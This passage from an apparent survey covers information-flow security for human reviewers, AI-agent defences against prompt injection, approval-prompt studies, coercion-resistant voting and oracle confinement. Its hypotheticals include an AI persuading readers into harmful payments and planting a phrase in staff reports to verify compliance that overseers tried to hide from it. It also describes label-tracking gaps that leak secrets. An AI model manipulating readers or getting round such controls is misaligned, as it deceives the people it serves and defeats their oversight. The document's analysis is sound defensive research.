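Access control does not remove the problem. The supplier lacks permission to declassify anything but can influence the reviewer, who has it. Myers and colleagues call robustness the stronger notion because it also rules out influence on somebody else's decision.

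### Endorsing the verdict

A designer can still declare the verdict trustworthy. Myers and colleagues add an endorsement operation for cases where strict robustness rules out too much. The weaker guarantee, which they call qualified robustness, gives untrusted code and data a limited ability to affect what a system releases. In a guard, endorsing the verdict would mean assuming that the supplier cannot fool the reviewer.

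Nonmalleable information flow, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden proposed in 2017, also limits this move. It combines robust declassification with a rule they call transparent endorsement, under which a system may endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read them. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but if the auction accepts a sealed value equal to her bid plus one as his own, he beats her without learning what she offered. Transparent endorsement stops the auction from accepting that value, because Bob could not have read it.

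Robust declassification allows only trusted data to go from secret to public, and transparent endorsement allows only public data to go from untrusted to trusted. Data that are both secret and untrusted can therefore be neither declassified nor endorsed. The reviewer's verdict on the bridge message is both secret and untrusted because it depends on a secret line and on the supplier's words. A design that lets that verdict control the release does not follow the two rules, even if the program records the verdict as a fresh keystroke from a trusted person.

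Nonmalleability restricts a reviewer who screens an AI's public advice far less than one who protects secrets. An untrusted adviser can read the advice it wrote, so transparent endorsement allows a system to treat that advice as trusted once a reviewer has approved it. The adviser's wording can still sway both kinds of reviewer.

### Deciding without reading

Designers can restore robustness by keeping untrusted text out of the reviewer's decision, or reduce the damage by limiting how the text can affect that decision.

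The reviewer could base the decision only on facts that the supplier can't alter, such as which file a line came from, who requested it, and the date on a trusted clock. The content must also come from a trusted source, because otherwise the reviewer, deciding without reading it, would release whatever the supplier put in. In the bridge example, the guard would drop the supplier's wrapper and send either the line from the road report or nothing. However, the reviewer would no longer notice a secret in the wrong file and couldn't handle free prose, which was the reason for having a Security Watch Officer.

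Checking messages against a fixed list still provides some inspection of the text. Rushby's 1981 paper describes an automated example in a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it enters a network. The network needs readable headers to route the messages, so the headers travel unencrypted by a separate path called the bypass. The software that writes the headers is too large to verify and might use the bypass to send out users' data. Rushby therefore put a censor on the bypass, a small program that checks, by rigid procedures, whether the traffic looks like legitimate protocol exchanges. He judged that a fairly simple censor could reduce the capacity for illicit communication to an acceptable level.

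The capacity doesn't fall to zero, since the software can still choose among the headers that pass. A checklist applied to untrusted text is therefore not strictly robust, but it lets the designer calculate a limit on how much information gets out. Suppose a guard passes only forms that name one of 4 roads and one of 16 departure times. There are 64 possible forms, so each carries at most 6 bits. Twenty forms a day carry at most 120 bits, enough for 24 letters at five bits each. A person, rather than a program, can apply the checklist, provided they answer only the questions on it. If the questions concern trusted records and the content is also trusted, the release is fully robust. But any message that doesn't fit the form has to stay on HIGH, however harmless it is.

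Trusted staff could also write the permitted messages in advance, for example "convoy on time", "convoy delayed", "send fuel" and "no change". If the reviewer chooses among them using trusted information, without reading the supplier's text, the supplier has no influence. If an untrusted program chooses and the reviewer only confirms, the program controls two bits per message and none of the wording. Fixed messages rule out persuasive prose, but LOW can receive only what somebody thought of beforehand. A false "convoy delayed" may also be enough to send an escort home, as with the shopkeeper's "buy".

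### The reviewer as a reader

The reviewer reads every message, including those they don't release. This was harmless in guards for classified files, because the reviewers were cleared for everything on HIGH. It matters when the aim is to limit what a message can influence, because a withheld message can still influence the reviewer.

The formal policy already allows a blocked message to influence what L receives. Suppose a trusted clerk, G, also sends messages through the reviewer, D. H writes a message (h), the reviewer blocks it (b), the clerk writes a message (g), and the reviewer releases that one (d). Working backwards from L, d stays because D may affect L, and g stays because G may affect D. The block b stays because D is already in the set, and h stays because H may affect D. No action is removed, so the definition puts no limit on how the blocked message may change what L receives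 from the clerk. If the blocked message claimed that the clerk was unreliable, the reviewer might hold back the clerk's next warning, and the system would still count as secure. Zhang's restriction to release actions would not help, since d is a release.

The arrow from D to L is only one of many ways the reviewer at D can pass on an influence, since the reviewer also talks to colleagues and attends meetings outside the machine.

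Suppose a company places a reviewer between an AI and its staff. The AI writes that a supplier is about to fail, and the reviewer blocks the warning as unsupported. That afternoon, the reviewer sits on the committee that votes on renewing the supplier's contract. If a blocked warning changes the reviewer's vote one time in twenty, and the reviewer blocks 200 such warnings a year, each before a relevant vote, then about ten votes a year change because of messages the guard logged as blocked.

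If the company barred reviewers from decisions that the messages might influence, as under the Chinese Wall, the reviewers would have no stake in the business but would also know less about it, and may be worse at telling a sound warning from a false one. The company could also have a program reject plainly unsuitable messages, so that the reviewer reads fewer. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions on their own accounts can't be kept out of the decisions in this way, because those decisions are their own.

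## AI agents whose users approve each exception

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a user's request, chooses tools such as an email client, and calls them on the user's behalf. If a policy forbids one of those calls, the agent can ask the user to allow it, and the user then has the authority to endorse or declassify. Unlike a reviewer at a message guard, who decides about other people's messages, the user decides about actions on their own email, calendar and bank account.

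Agents need such policies because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Somebody who emails the user can put an instruction in the message, and the model may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Some defences try to recognise malicious text, but CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, label data by its source, so their protection doesn't depend on spotting an attack.

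### Two models and a set of labels

Both systems use two language models. The planner chooses the tool calls and normally doesn't see untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, the planner turns the user's request into a program. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. A payment tool's policy might require the account number to come from a trusted source. According to *SPA*, CaMeL's security therefore depends on people writing every tool's policy correctly and completely.

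*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read them. When data from two sources are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. FIDES allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of action and its details are trusted. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data.

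FIDES stores an untrusted email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so that the email doesn't restrict everything the planner does afterwards. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, which makes its own context untrusted, or ask the quarantined model a question about the contents and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". FIDES labels such an answer as untrusted and as carrying at most one bit of information.

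### One email task

In an example adapted from Costa and colleagues, Dana asks her agent to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting. In one email, Alice asks Dana to meet with her and Charlie on Friday at 3pm. The policy allows one bit of untrusted influence on whether the agent creates an event, but requires the list of participants to be trusted.

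| Step | What happens | Label on the result | Planner's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana makes her request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The agent reads the emails and stores their text in variables | Untrusted; Alice's email readable by Dana and Alice | Trusted |
| 3 | The quarantined model answers whether any email asks for a meeting | Untrusted, yes or no | Trusted |
| 4 | The planner opens the answer, "yes" | Untrusted, yes or no | Untrusted, one bit |
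| 5 | The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable | Untrusted text; readable by Dana and Alice | Untrusted, one bit |
| 6 | The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable | Blocked | Untrusted, one bit |

The call breaks both rules. The participant list comes from untrusted text, and the invitation would send Charlie details from an email that only Dana and Alice may read.

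FIDES blocks the call at this point. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into Prudentia, which sends a blocked call to the user for approval. Dana sees a request to create the event, and the tool runs if she approves.

Prudentia also lets the planner ask Dana to endorse the email before the planner reads it. If she does, the email becomes trusted and the planner can act on it without further requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Approving the actions one by one takes ten decisions, but endorsing the email takes one. The researchers left out a similar option to declassify private data wholesale, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

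Without exceptions, strict policies stop a lot of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. When nobody attacked it, an unprotected agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies on completed 52.5%. Many of those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid. No attack in the set got past the policies.

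### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. If a run starts from stored data d₁ and performs operations g on it, then for any stored data d₂ with the same public contents as d₁, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public contents. The operations stay fixed in this comparison, so the property doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of operations.

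For example, an agent might read Dana's private email and write "busy" in her public calendar only if the email mentions a job interview. Writing "busy" has the same public effect whatever the email says, so explicit secrecy holds. A colleague who sees the entry may still guess that Dana has an interview. Costa and colleagues thought noninterference too restrictive, because an agent could use almost no tools with public effects after reading something secret.

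Explicit secrecy covers confidentiality, and for integrity FIDES guarantees that a consequential tool call runs only if its labels satisfy the policy. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to its user as inconsequential, so the checks apply to tool calls but not to what the user reads. An untrusted email can therefore still shape a summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave everything out. Costa and colleagues note that a designer could check replies as well. In reviewing the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, they set aside those that changed only text, since these did not redirect the agent or break confidentiality. Such changes may still matter to a user who acts on the altered text.

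CaMeL has no comparable theorem. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program assigns to the variable, so a skipped assignment can leak a secret. The checks also run inside a retry loop that the labels don't cover, and each retry can reveal another bit.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. They proved noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem is probabilistic because a model's answers vary from run to run. It does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, which applies to the interpreter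 that calls the model. The guarantee weakens wherever a program uses the language's operation for endorsing data.

Two other successors offer weaker guarantees than noninterference but treat approvals in more detail. In *APPA*, a ruling by an authority, who may be a person, covers one exact call and changes no labels. The theorem guarantees that no call breaks a release rule unless a recorded ruling covers it. The ruling must also stay within a mandate, set in advance, that limits what each authority may approve.

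Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, similarly ties each release of sensitive data to one payload, one recipient and one use. Permission to release a secret does not make untrusted data trusted. Zhang doesn't claim general noninterference. According to the threat model, the system doesn't prevent untrusted text from changing the model's plan or "a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery". If Dana approves the invitation, the system can show that Charlie received those details with her permission, but it can't control whom Charlie tells or what he decides to do on Friday.

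### Endorsement under untrusted control

In the LLMbda calculus, an endorsement has no effect if the program reaches it through control flow that depends on untrusted data. A program can endorse an email on the condition that the mail server has authenticated its sender. But if the condition is that the email says somebody has verified it, the email's own text determines whether the endorsement happens, so the email stays untrusted. The rule serves the same purpose as the robustness condition on message guards.

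Garby and colleagues also prove that an endorsement that changes only integrity leaves the guarantee about secrets intact. Prudentia lacks this separation because its policy lets the agent send data out if either the recipients may read the data or the planner's context is trusted. A context containing an email that Dana has endorsed still counts as trusted, so the agent may send private data to people who aren't on the list of readers. If she endorses a malicious email by mistake, she risks her secrets as well as her calendar.

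### What label the click should carry

The LLMbda rule covers programs, but we can apply it to Dana by treating her as a step in a program. Suppose the planner's model summarizes the email and she approves the meeting after reading the summary. Her click inherits the email's untrusted label through the summary, just as a guard reviewer's verdict inherits the message's label. Any endorsement that follows from the click is then under untrusted control and has no effect. On this strict reading, she could approve only on the basis of trusted information, such as who sent the email.

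Practical systems treat the user's click as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues list the user among the trusted parts of the system. Zhang also trusts an approval that the system has accepted, but he counts the free text a person types as something an attacker may control. This distinction is sensible because typed text can contain anything its author has just read, while buttons offer a few fixed choices. But which button the person clicks can depend on the email as much as the typed text does.

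FIDES already has a more accurate label for the user's click, "untrusted, yes or no". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly proposes soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each source. A policy could accept one bit of untrusted influence from the user, as it accepts one bit from the quarantined model. The harm that bit can do depends on what it controls. In APPA it decides whether one exact call runs, while in Prudentia endorsing an email can allow any number of later calls, which the email itself may suggest.

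Kolluri and colleagues say that approval prompts need careful design so that an attacker can't control what the user sees, but they leave that design to future work. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. Dana would then know that Charlie's name came from an outside email and not from her contacts. She would have some trusted evidence, but she would still be deciding about a call whose details an outsider wrote.

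Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose recording what the reviewer saw. Before an irreversible action, the only component with the necessary credentials checks that an approval exists for this exact item, under the current policy and on the path the program took. The approval record includes a snapshot of the evidence shown to the reviewer, so an auditor could later discover that the evidence was a summary written by the model. The check can't establish whether the approval was right, and the snapshot can't include anything the reviewer read elsewhere, such as the agent's earlier replies.

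### An experiment on approval prompts

How often people decide correctly depends partly on the design of the approval prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four designs. They were mainly interested in requests that look harmless until one knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the file contains the raw invoice rows.

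Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media communities, tested the designs, with 20 assigned to each. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, six legitimate and six that violated the user's instructions. The 960 decisions covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second design added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action. In the example, it showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not that this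 broke the instructions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence-oriented | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

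Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the conventional prompt to the consequence-oriented one. Legitimate approvals also fell, but by much less. Most of the improvement came when information was added to the prompt, before that information was rearranged.

The log and the consequence-oriented prompt contain the same facts, and the comparison between them was inconclusive. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence-oriented prompt lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

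The statements in the consequence-oriented prompt came from a monitor that records the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's account of them. In a separate test without participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence for the other six. In the experiment, the statements were always correct, so it did not test how people respond to a wrong summary, which Hossain and colleagues name as a necessary next study. That case also matters most for Dana, whose summary may have been influenced by the email it describes.

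The study was small, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. The volunteers were also judging somebody else's instructions. Users know their own intentions better, but may be impatient to get the task done.

### Approval fatigue

Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to look closely. Most users will rarely meet a malicious request, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. They cite earlier research in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resembled familiar ones.

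Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions as the agent ran, and none let users attach trust labels to data. Users therefore mostly approve actions without labels that would show whether their decision is based on untrusted text. Wang and colleagues say that one programming task, such as reorganising a module, can produce dozens of approval prompts. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not measure how fatigue changes decisions.

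To see how the incentives change when attacks are rare, suppose a company's staff receive 10,000 approval requests, 10 of them malicious, and decide as the experiment's volunteers did.

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Total time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.5 | About 830 | 45 hours |
| Consequence-oriented | 2.4 | About 1,415 | 92 hours |

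The better prompt stops about three more attacks, but it also takes 47 more hours and blocks nearly 600 more legitimate actions. With either prompt, more than 99% of refusals are mistakes. Staff who learned this would probably approve actions more readily, and the rate of unsafe approvals would rise.

Prudentia reduces the number of prompts by asking only about calls that the policy does not already allow. On the AgentDojo tasks, using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, against 36.8 for FIDES with an approval step added. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, against 75.7% for FIDES. The runs included no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed the user would approve every request. Fewer prompts may help people stay attentive, but these runs don't measure how accurate their remaining decisions would be.

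### A theorem that assumes a correct declassifier

Kolluri and colleagues say that, by design, no attacks succeed in their AgentDojo tests. This claim rests partly on their assumption that a person "would review and stop" harmful calls that result from prompt injection. Errors by users mean that this assumption often fails, though they don't refute the claim, which is conditional on it.

If each malicious request has a 24.2% chance of approval, as in the experiment, and the decisions are independent, the chance that a user approves at least one of five is 1 − 0.758⁵, or about 75%. With the conventional prompt, it is about 98%. Showing fewer prompts doesn't directly change these odds, because the filter removes requests that comply with the policy, and a harmful call of this kind doesn't comply. The protection has to come earlier, from hiding untrusted text so that the planner proposes fewer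 harmful calls.

A theorem could account for the user's errors. If n malicious calls reach the user, and the user approves each with probability at most β, the expected number of harmful approvals is at most nβ. But β has to cover every text an attacker could show the user, and an attacker would look for the texts most likely to mislead people. The experiment measured an average over a fixed set of scenarios, so it gives no upper limit on β for such texts.

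Some guarantees hold even if β is 1. In APPA, the mandate limits what an authority may approve, so a designer can prove that certain actions never happen whatever the user clicks. If Dana's mandate covers invitations but not payments, her agent can't pay anyone, even if an email persuades her to approve the payment. The agent also can't make payments she wants. She would have to make those herself on her bank's website, where the mandate doesn't apply, perhaps after reading her agent's summary of the same email.

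## Voting and login protocols that model the person as a process

The guarantees for AI agents either assumed that users would stop harmful calls or allowed for users who approve anything. Researchers who work on voting and login protocols describe people in more detail, because the attacks they study work through people. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between several parties. These researchers model the voter or bank customer as one of the parties, list the actions that person can take, and prove properties of the whole exchange.

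### Votes that nobody can prove

A voter who leaves a polling booth can lie about her vote, and nobody can check. Online voting can remove that protection. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a common design in which each voter encrypts her choice, signs it and posts it on a public board. A set of servers shuffles the ballots while decrypting them, so that nobody can match a vote to a name. But a coercer can give the voter an already encrypted ballot for his candidate and check that she has posted it. He can also demand her private signing key and test it against the matching public key. A vote buyer can use the same checks.

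Benaloh and Tuinstra introduced receipt-freeness in 1994. A voting scheme is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to an attacker how she voted, even if she wants to. The Air Force relied on its captain to keep quiet, but a voter who is selling her vote has an incentive to talk. A receipt-free scheme lets her talk, because nothing she says or hands over can prove how she voted. The property is hard to achieve. Hirt and Sako showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's own scheme lacked it, and Okamoto found that a scheme he had proposed lacked it too.

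The formal definition of receipt-freeness compares two runs, as noninterference does. In one run, the voter votes Red, as the coercer demands, and gives him every secret she holds. In the other, she votes Blue and gives him invented secrets. Another voter casts the opposite vote each time, so the totals match. The scheme is receipt-free if she can invent secrets that leave the coercer unable to tell the two runs apart. In *Receipt-freeness*, Delaune, Kremer and Ryan expressed this as observational equivalence, which means that no outside process can distinguish two systems by exchanging messages with them.

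Writing down the definition led them to notice a new kind of attack. In some protocols the coercer supplies data for the voter to use, and he can send garbage to test whether she is obeying him. A voter who can't recognise garbage doesn't know what an obedient voter's run would look like, so she can't imitate one. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan later applied formal definitions to three published protocols in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009). They warned that schemes designed to resist coercion may fail when election officials are corrupt.

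### A credential that casts no vote

Under a receipt-free protocol, a coercer can still order a voter to submit randomly composed ballot material, which probably wastes her vote. He can also order her not to vote and check the public record of who took part, or take her key after registration and vote in her place. Juels and colleagues proposed a stronger property, coercion-resistance, under which the coercer cannot tell whether she has complied with any of these demands.

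Their scheme lets the voter hand over a credential that doesn't work. Suppose a coercer wants Mara to vote Red, and she prefers Blue.

1. At registration, Mara receives a secret value over a channel that nobody can tap, such as the post. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of it beside her name.
2. The coercer demands her credential. She generates a fake one and gives him that.
3. He posts a Red ballot containing the fake credential in encrypted form. Ballots carry no names and arrive over an anonymous channel.
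4. Mara posts a Blue ballot with her real credential.
5. When voting ends, the servers shuffle the ballots and compare the hidden credentials with the encrypted list. Their test reveals whether two encrypted values are equal, but not what the values are. They drop ballots whose credentials match nobody on the list, and publish the totals with a proof that anyone can check.

The coercer can see how many ballots had bad credentials, but this number does not expose Mara if officials or other people also post some invalid ballots.

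Juels and colleagues define coercion-resistance by a game. A coin toss decides whether Mara gives the coercer her real credential and casts no ballot, or gives him a fake one and votes as she likes. The coercer may cast ballots with whatever he received. He then sees the results and guesses which of the two she did. The definition compares him with an idealised coercer who learns nothing except the election totals. The scheme is coercion-resistant if

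|P(coercer guesses correctly) − P(idealised coercer guesses correctly)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power as the encryption keys get longer.

The coercer may learn something from the totals alone. Suppose 100 other people vote, each equally likely to choose Red or Blue. If Mara obeys, the coercer's Red ballot counts. If she deceives him, the servers drop that ballot and count her Blue one, so the two cases differ by one vote. The idealised coercer's best guess about whether she obeyed is right about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. With 10,000 other voters, it is right 50.4% of the time. But if he knows that everyone else will vote Red, one Blue vote proves that Mara disobeyed. Juels and colleagues point out that this holds for any election scheme, since coercion-resistance depends on the coercer's uncertainty about other voters.

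The proof also assumes that Mara receives her credential without interference, that the coercer does not obtain a record of her registration afterwards, and that he does not watch her continuously, since he would then see her vote. Assumptions about registration are easy to get wrong. Civitas is a voting system based on this scheme, and its designers claimed that it was coercion-resistant. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) showed that, under the designers' own conditions, Civitas is not coercion-resistant if the voter wants to vote for a specific candidate. Dishonest registration officials can tell the coercer who has registered, so if he orders a voter not to register, he will find out if she disobeys.

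Even the definition of coercion resistance is disputed. *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance* (Haines and Smyth, 2019) examined four formal definitions, including the one from 2005, and judged all but one unsuitable. The remaining one requires too much combinatorial analysis to apply immediately. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls fake credentials and similar techniques "a partial solution at best", partly because they are hard to use, and lists a rigorous model of humans in voting protocols as an open problem.

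The theorem does not establish whether the coercer's order affects Mara's vote. She may be too frightened to hand over a fake, or may believe that he can detect it. She gets a safe way to disobey, and the coercer loses the evidence that would let him punish or pay her. A person who persuades Mara needs no such evidence. The definition covers every possible rule by which a voter might choose her ballot, so the theorem still holds if the coercer talks her into liking Red, because she becomes a voter who chooses Red.

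### People who make mistakes

Mara also carries out her part of the protocol perfectly. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) described people who deviate from their role, and defined a human error as any such deviation, whatever the reason.

Basin and colleagues represent the state of the system as a collection of facts, such as "Theo knows this password" or "this message is on the network". Rules remove some facts and add others, and a run is a sequence of rule applications. They modeled three kinds of people this way.

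An infallible person has only the rules for the protocol's own steps. Security proofs usually assume this kind of person.

An untrained person has a store of items with tags such as "password" or "payment". At any time they can invent a new item, send any item they know to anyone over any channel, or accept and remember an item from anyone. They may therefore follow any instruction an attacker gives them.

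A rule-following person can do whatever an untrained person can, except that the analysis discards every run that breaks one of their guidelines. Basin and colleagues formalised four guidelines:

- never send anyone an item with a certain tag, such as a private key;
- send such an item only to one named recipient, over a channel that keeps it confidential;
- never accept an item with a certain tag, such as a link to a software update;
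- whenever an item with a certain tag arrives, compare it with the version already known, and reject the whole message if they differ.

Tamarin, a program that analyses protocols automatically, either proved a security property or found an attack. The attacker controlled the network and could recruit any number of other untrained people.

In MP-Auth, one of the protocols, Theo logs in to his bank on a laptop that an attacker controls, but he also has a trusted phone. The phone displays the name of the bank, and he types his password only on the phone, which encrypts it before passing it on. If Theo is infallible, the login is secure. If he is untrained, he may type the password on the laptop, and the attacker can then log in as him. The login can be proved secure even if he is otherwise untrained, as long as he enters his password only on the phone.

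Payments are harder to protect. Theo enters a payment on the laptop, the bank sends the details to his phone, and he presses OK. An untrained Theo may press OK without reading the screen and so approve the attacker's payment. No combination of the four guidelines prevents this, because he can still press OK without looking at the payment. Basin and colleagues changed the protocol so that the phone shows a random code next to the payment details, and Theo has to type the code. This makes him look at the screen, though he may still copy the code without checking the payment. If he also follows the guideline on comparing, the payment is secure, because he rejects any message whose payment differs from the one on his note and so doesn't get the code.

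They compared six phone-based protocols in this way, adding a payment message to those that lacked one. The table shows whether the bank can be sure that a payment came from Theo.

| Protocol | What Theo does | Infallible | Compares with his note | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolproof | Enters the payment on the phone, which signs it | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Cronto, Google 2-Step, one-time password by SMS | Copies a code that arrives with the payment details | Secure | Secure | Attack |
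| MP-Auth with OK button | Presses OK | Secure | Attack | Attack |
| MP-Auth with code | Types a code shown with the payment details | Secure | Secure | Attack |
| Sound-Proof | Nothing; the phone and laptop compare background noise | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

Phoolproof's guarantee holds whatever mistakes Theo makes during the protocol, because he supplies the payment himself and never has to judge one that somebody else wrote. Dana's equivalent would be to write the invitation herself. Every other protocol in the table that can secure a payment relies on Theo to check it, as Dana's agent relies on her to check the calendar event. An earlier framework rated Cronto and Phoolproof equal in every security category, and the difference appeared only when the analysis included human error.

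Basin and colleagues acknowledge that most people don't fit neatly into one of their types. A rule-following person in their model never misapplies a guideline. A more realistic person would know some of the protocol, remember some guidelines and slip occasionally, but modelling such a person would greatly increase the number of runs to check. Later work covers more kinds of error. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022) arranges human threats in a lattice that others can extend, and *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) analyses how one person's mistake changes what the other participants do, even when nobody is attacking.

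### Leaks that give nobody an advantage

Receipt-freeness prevents voters from obtaining evidence of how they voted, because a coercer could use it. Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016) generalized this idea in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, arguing that a leak matters only if it helps somebody defeat the purpose of the system.

Their example is a bank whose telephone service identifies customers by birth date, address and mother's maiden name. The first two are easy to find. Suppose a customer mentions an ancestor's maiden name in a blog post. If the ancestor is her mother, an intruder can phone the bank, pass the check, redirect password-recovery messages and eventually empty the account. If it is her grandmother, the post is probably harmless. The two names are the same kind of word with the same kind of meaning, so inspecting the words will not show which one is dangerous.

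Jamroga and Tabatabaei modelled both versions of the post. Noninterference fails in each, because the intruder reads something he would not have read if the customer had published nothing. They then asked what he could do with it. A strategy determines his next action from everything he has observed so far, and it is surely winning if he reaches his goal in every run consistent with it. A system is effectively secure if attackers have no surely winning strategy for violating its goal. In the version with the mother's name, the intruder reads the post and gives the bank the right answer. In the other version, he knows the grandmother's name but can't tell which of two possible names is the mother's, and no single answer works for both.

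An attacker may also succeed because of faults unrelated to information. To separate out these cases, Jamroga and Tabatabaei compare the system with an idealised variant that has the same states and actions. In the variant, they merge the attacker's observations only as far as noninterference requires, and they prove that exactly one such variant exists for every system. If the attacker can enforce a violation in the real system but not in the variant, the violation is due to the leak. If a bank let anyone log in without asking a question, the attacker would succeed in both, so the test would not attribute the violation to the blog.

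Whether a system counts as effectively secure depends on whose goals the analyst includes. According to a footnote in the paper, publishing your maternal grandmother's maiden name may endanger your mother if she also banks by phone. The definition also leaves out probability. If the two possible names are equally likely, an intruder who guesses gets into the account half the time, yet the system still counts as effectively secure.

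### When the message is free text and works through belief

Voters choose from a short list of candidates, and Theo's phone shows a payment in a known format, but an AI's answer can contain any text. Basin and colleagues' model of an untrained person still covers someone who reads such an answer, because it lets the person receive and do anything. A proof about such a reader can rule out only outcomes that no human mistake could cause. Dana's mandate gives her agent this kind of guarantee. The model gives no guarantee, however, against actions the reader has the power to take.

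Guidelines can recover some of it when people can recognise the kind of item they cover. An employee can follow the rule "never take an account number from the AI", because account numbers are easy to spot. The rule "never take a reason to distrust the auditor from the AI" is much harder to follow, because a reason can be spread over several answers that never mention the auditor's honesty, whereas every item in the formal model arrives with a tag.

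Free text also weakens the protection that voters get. Juels and colleagues excluded write-in votes, which let people enter a name that isn't on the list of candidates. A coercer could order Mara to write in a particular string of random letters and then look for it in the published results. If the string is there, she has obeyed and wasted her vote. An AI could use the same trick on its readers. Suppose a company hides from an AI whether staff followed its advice, so that the AI can't make promises or threats that depend on their obedience. If the AI can read the staff's published reports, it could ask them to include an unusual phrase and check whether the phrase appears.

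An AI that convinces people doesn't need to check whether they complied. The strategic definition is of little help in this case. If the AI takes the intruder's place and the reader may respond in any way, a surely winning strategy must succeed even against a reader who ignores every word, and advice alone almost never does. An AI that persuaded nine readers in ten to make a harmful payment would therefore count as effectively harmless. A useful assessment would need probabilities for how readers respond.

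The proofs about voters and bank customers also rely on something fixed before the attacker got involved. Mara has the credential she received at registration, and Theo has a note of the payment he wants to make, which Basin and colleagues assume reflects his real intention. Their guideline on comparing works for the same reason as Lampson's masking, in which the customer can work out the correct bill in advance. But Theo might ask an AI whom to pay, copy its answer onto his note, and enter the payment. The payment shown on his phone would match the note, and he would be right to confirm it. The payment would satisfy the theorem even if the AI had named the wrong person.

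## Question-answering AI: answers scored as if unread, and an operator in a sealed room

Theo could check a payment against his own note, but people who consult an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) usually have nothing to check its answer against. Two groups of researchers have therefore tried to remove the AI's reason to influence its readers, rather than make the readers harder to influence.

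### The objection to oracles

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses the proposal to build oracles. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons why confinement might help. It would remove physical means of escape, such as access to a factory, and it would avoid a dispute about values. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would each want a freely acting AI to share their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

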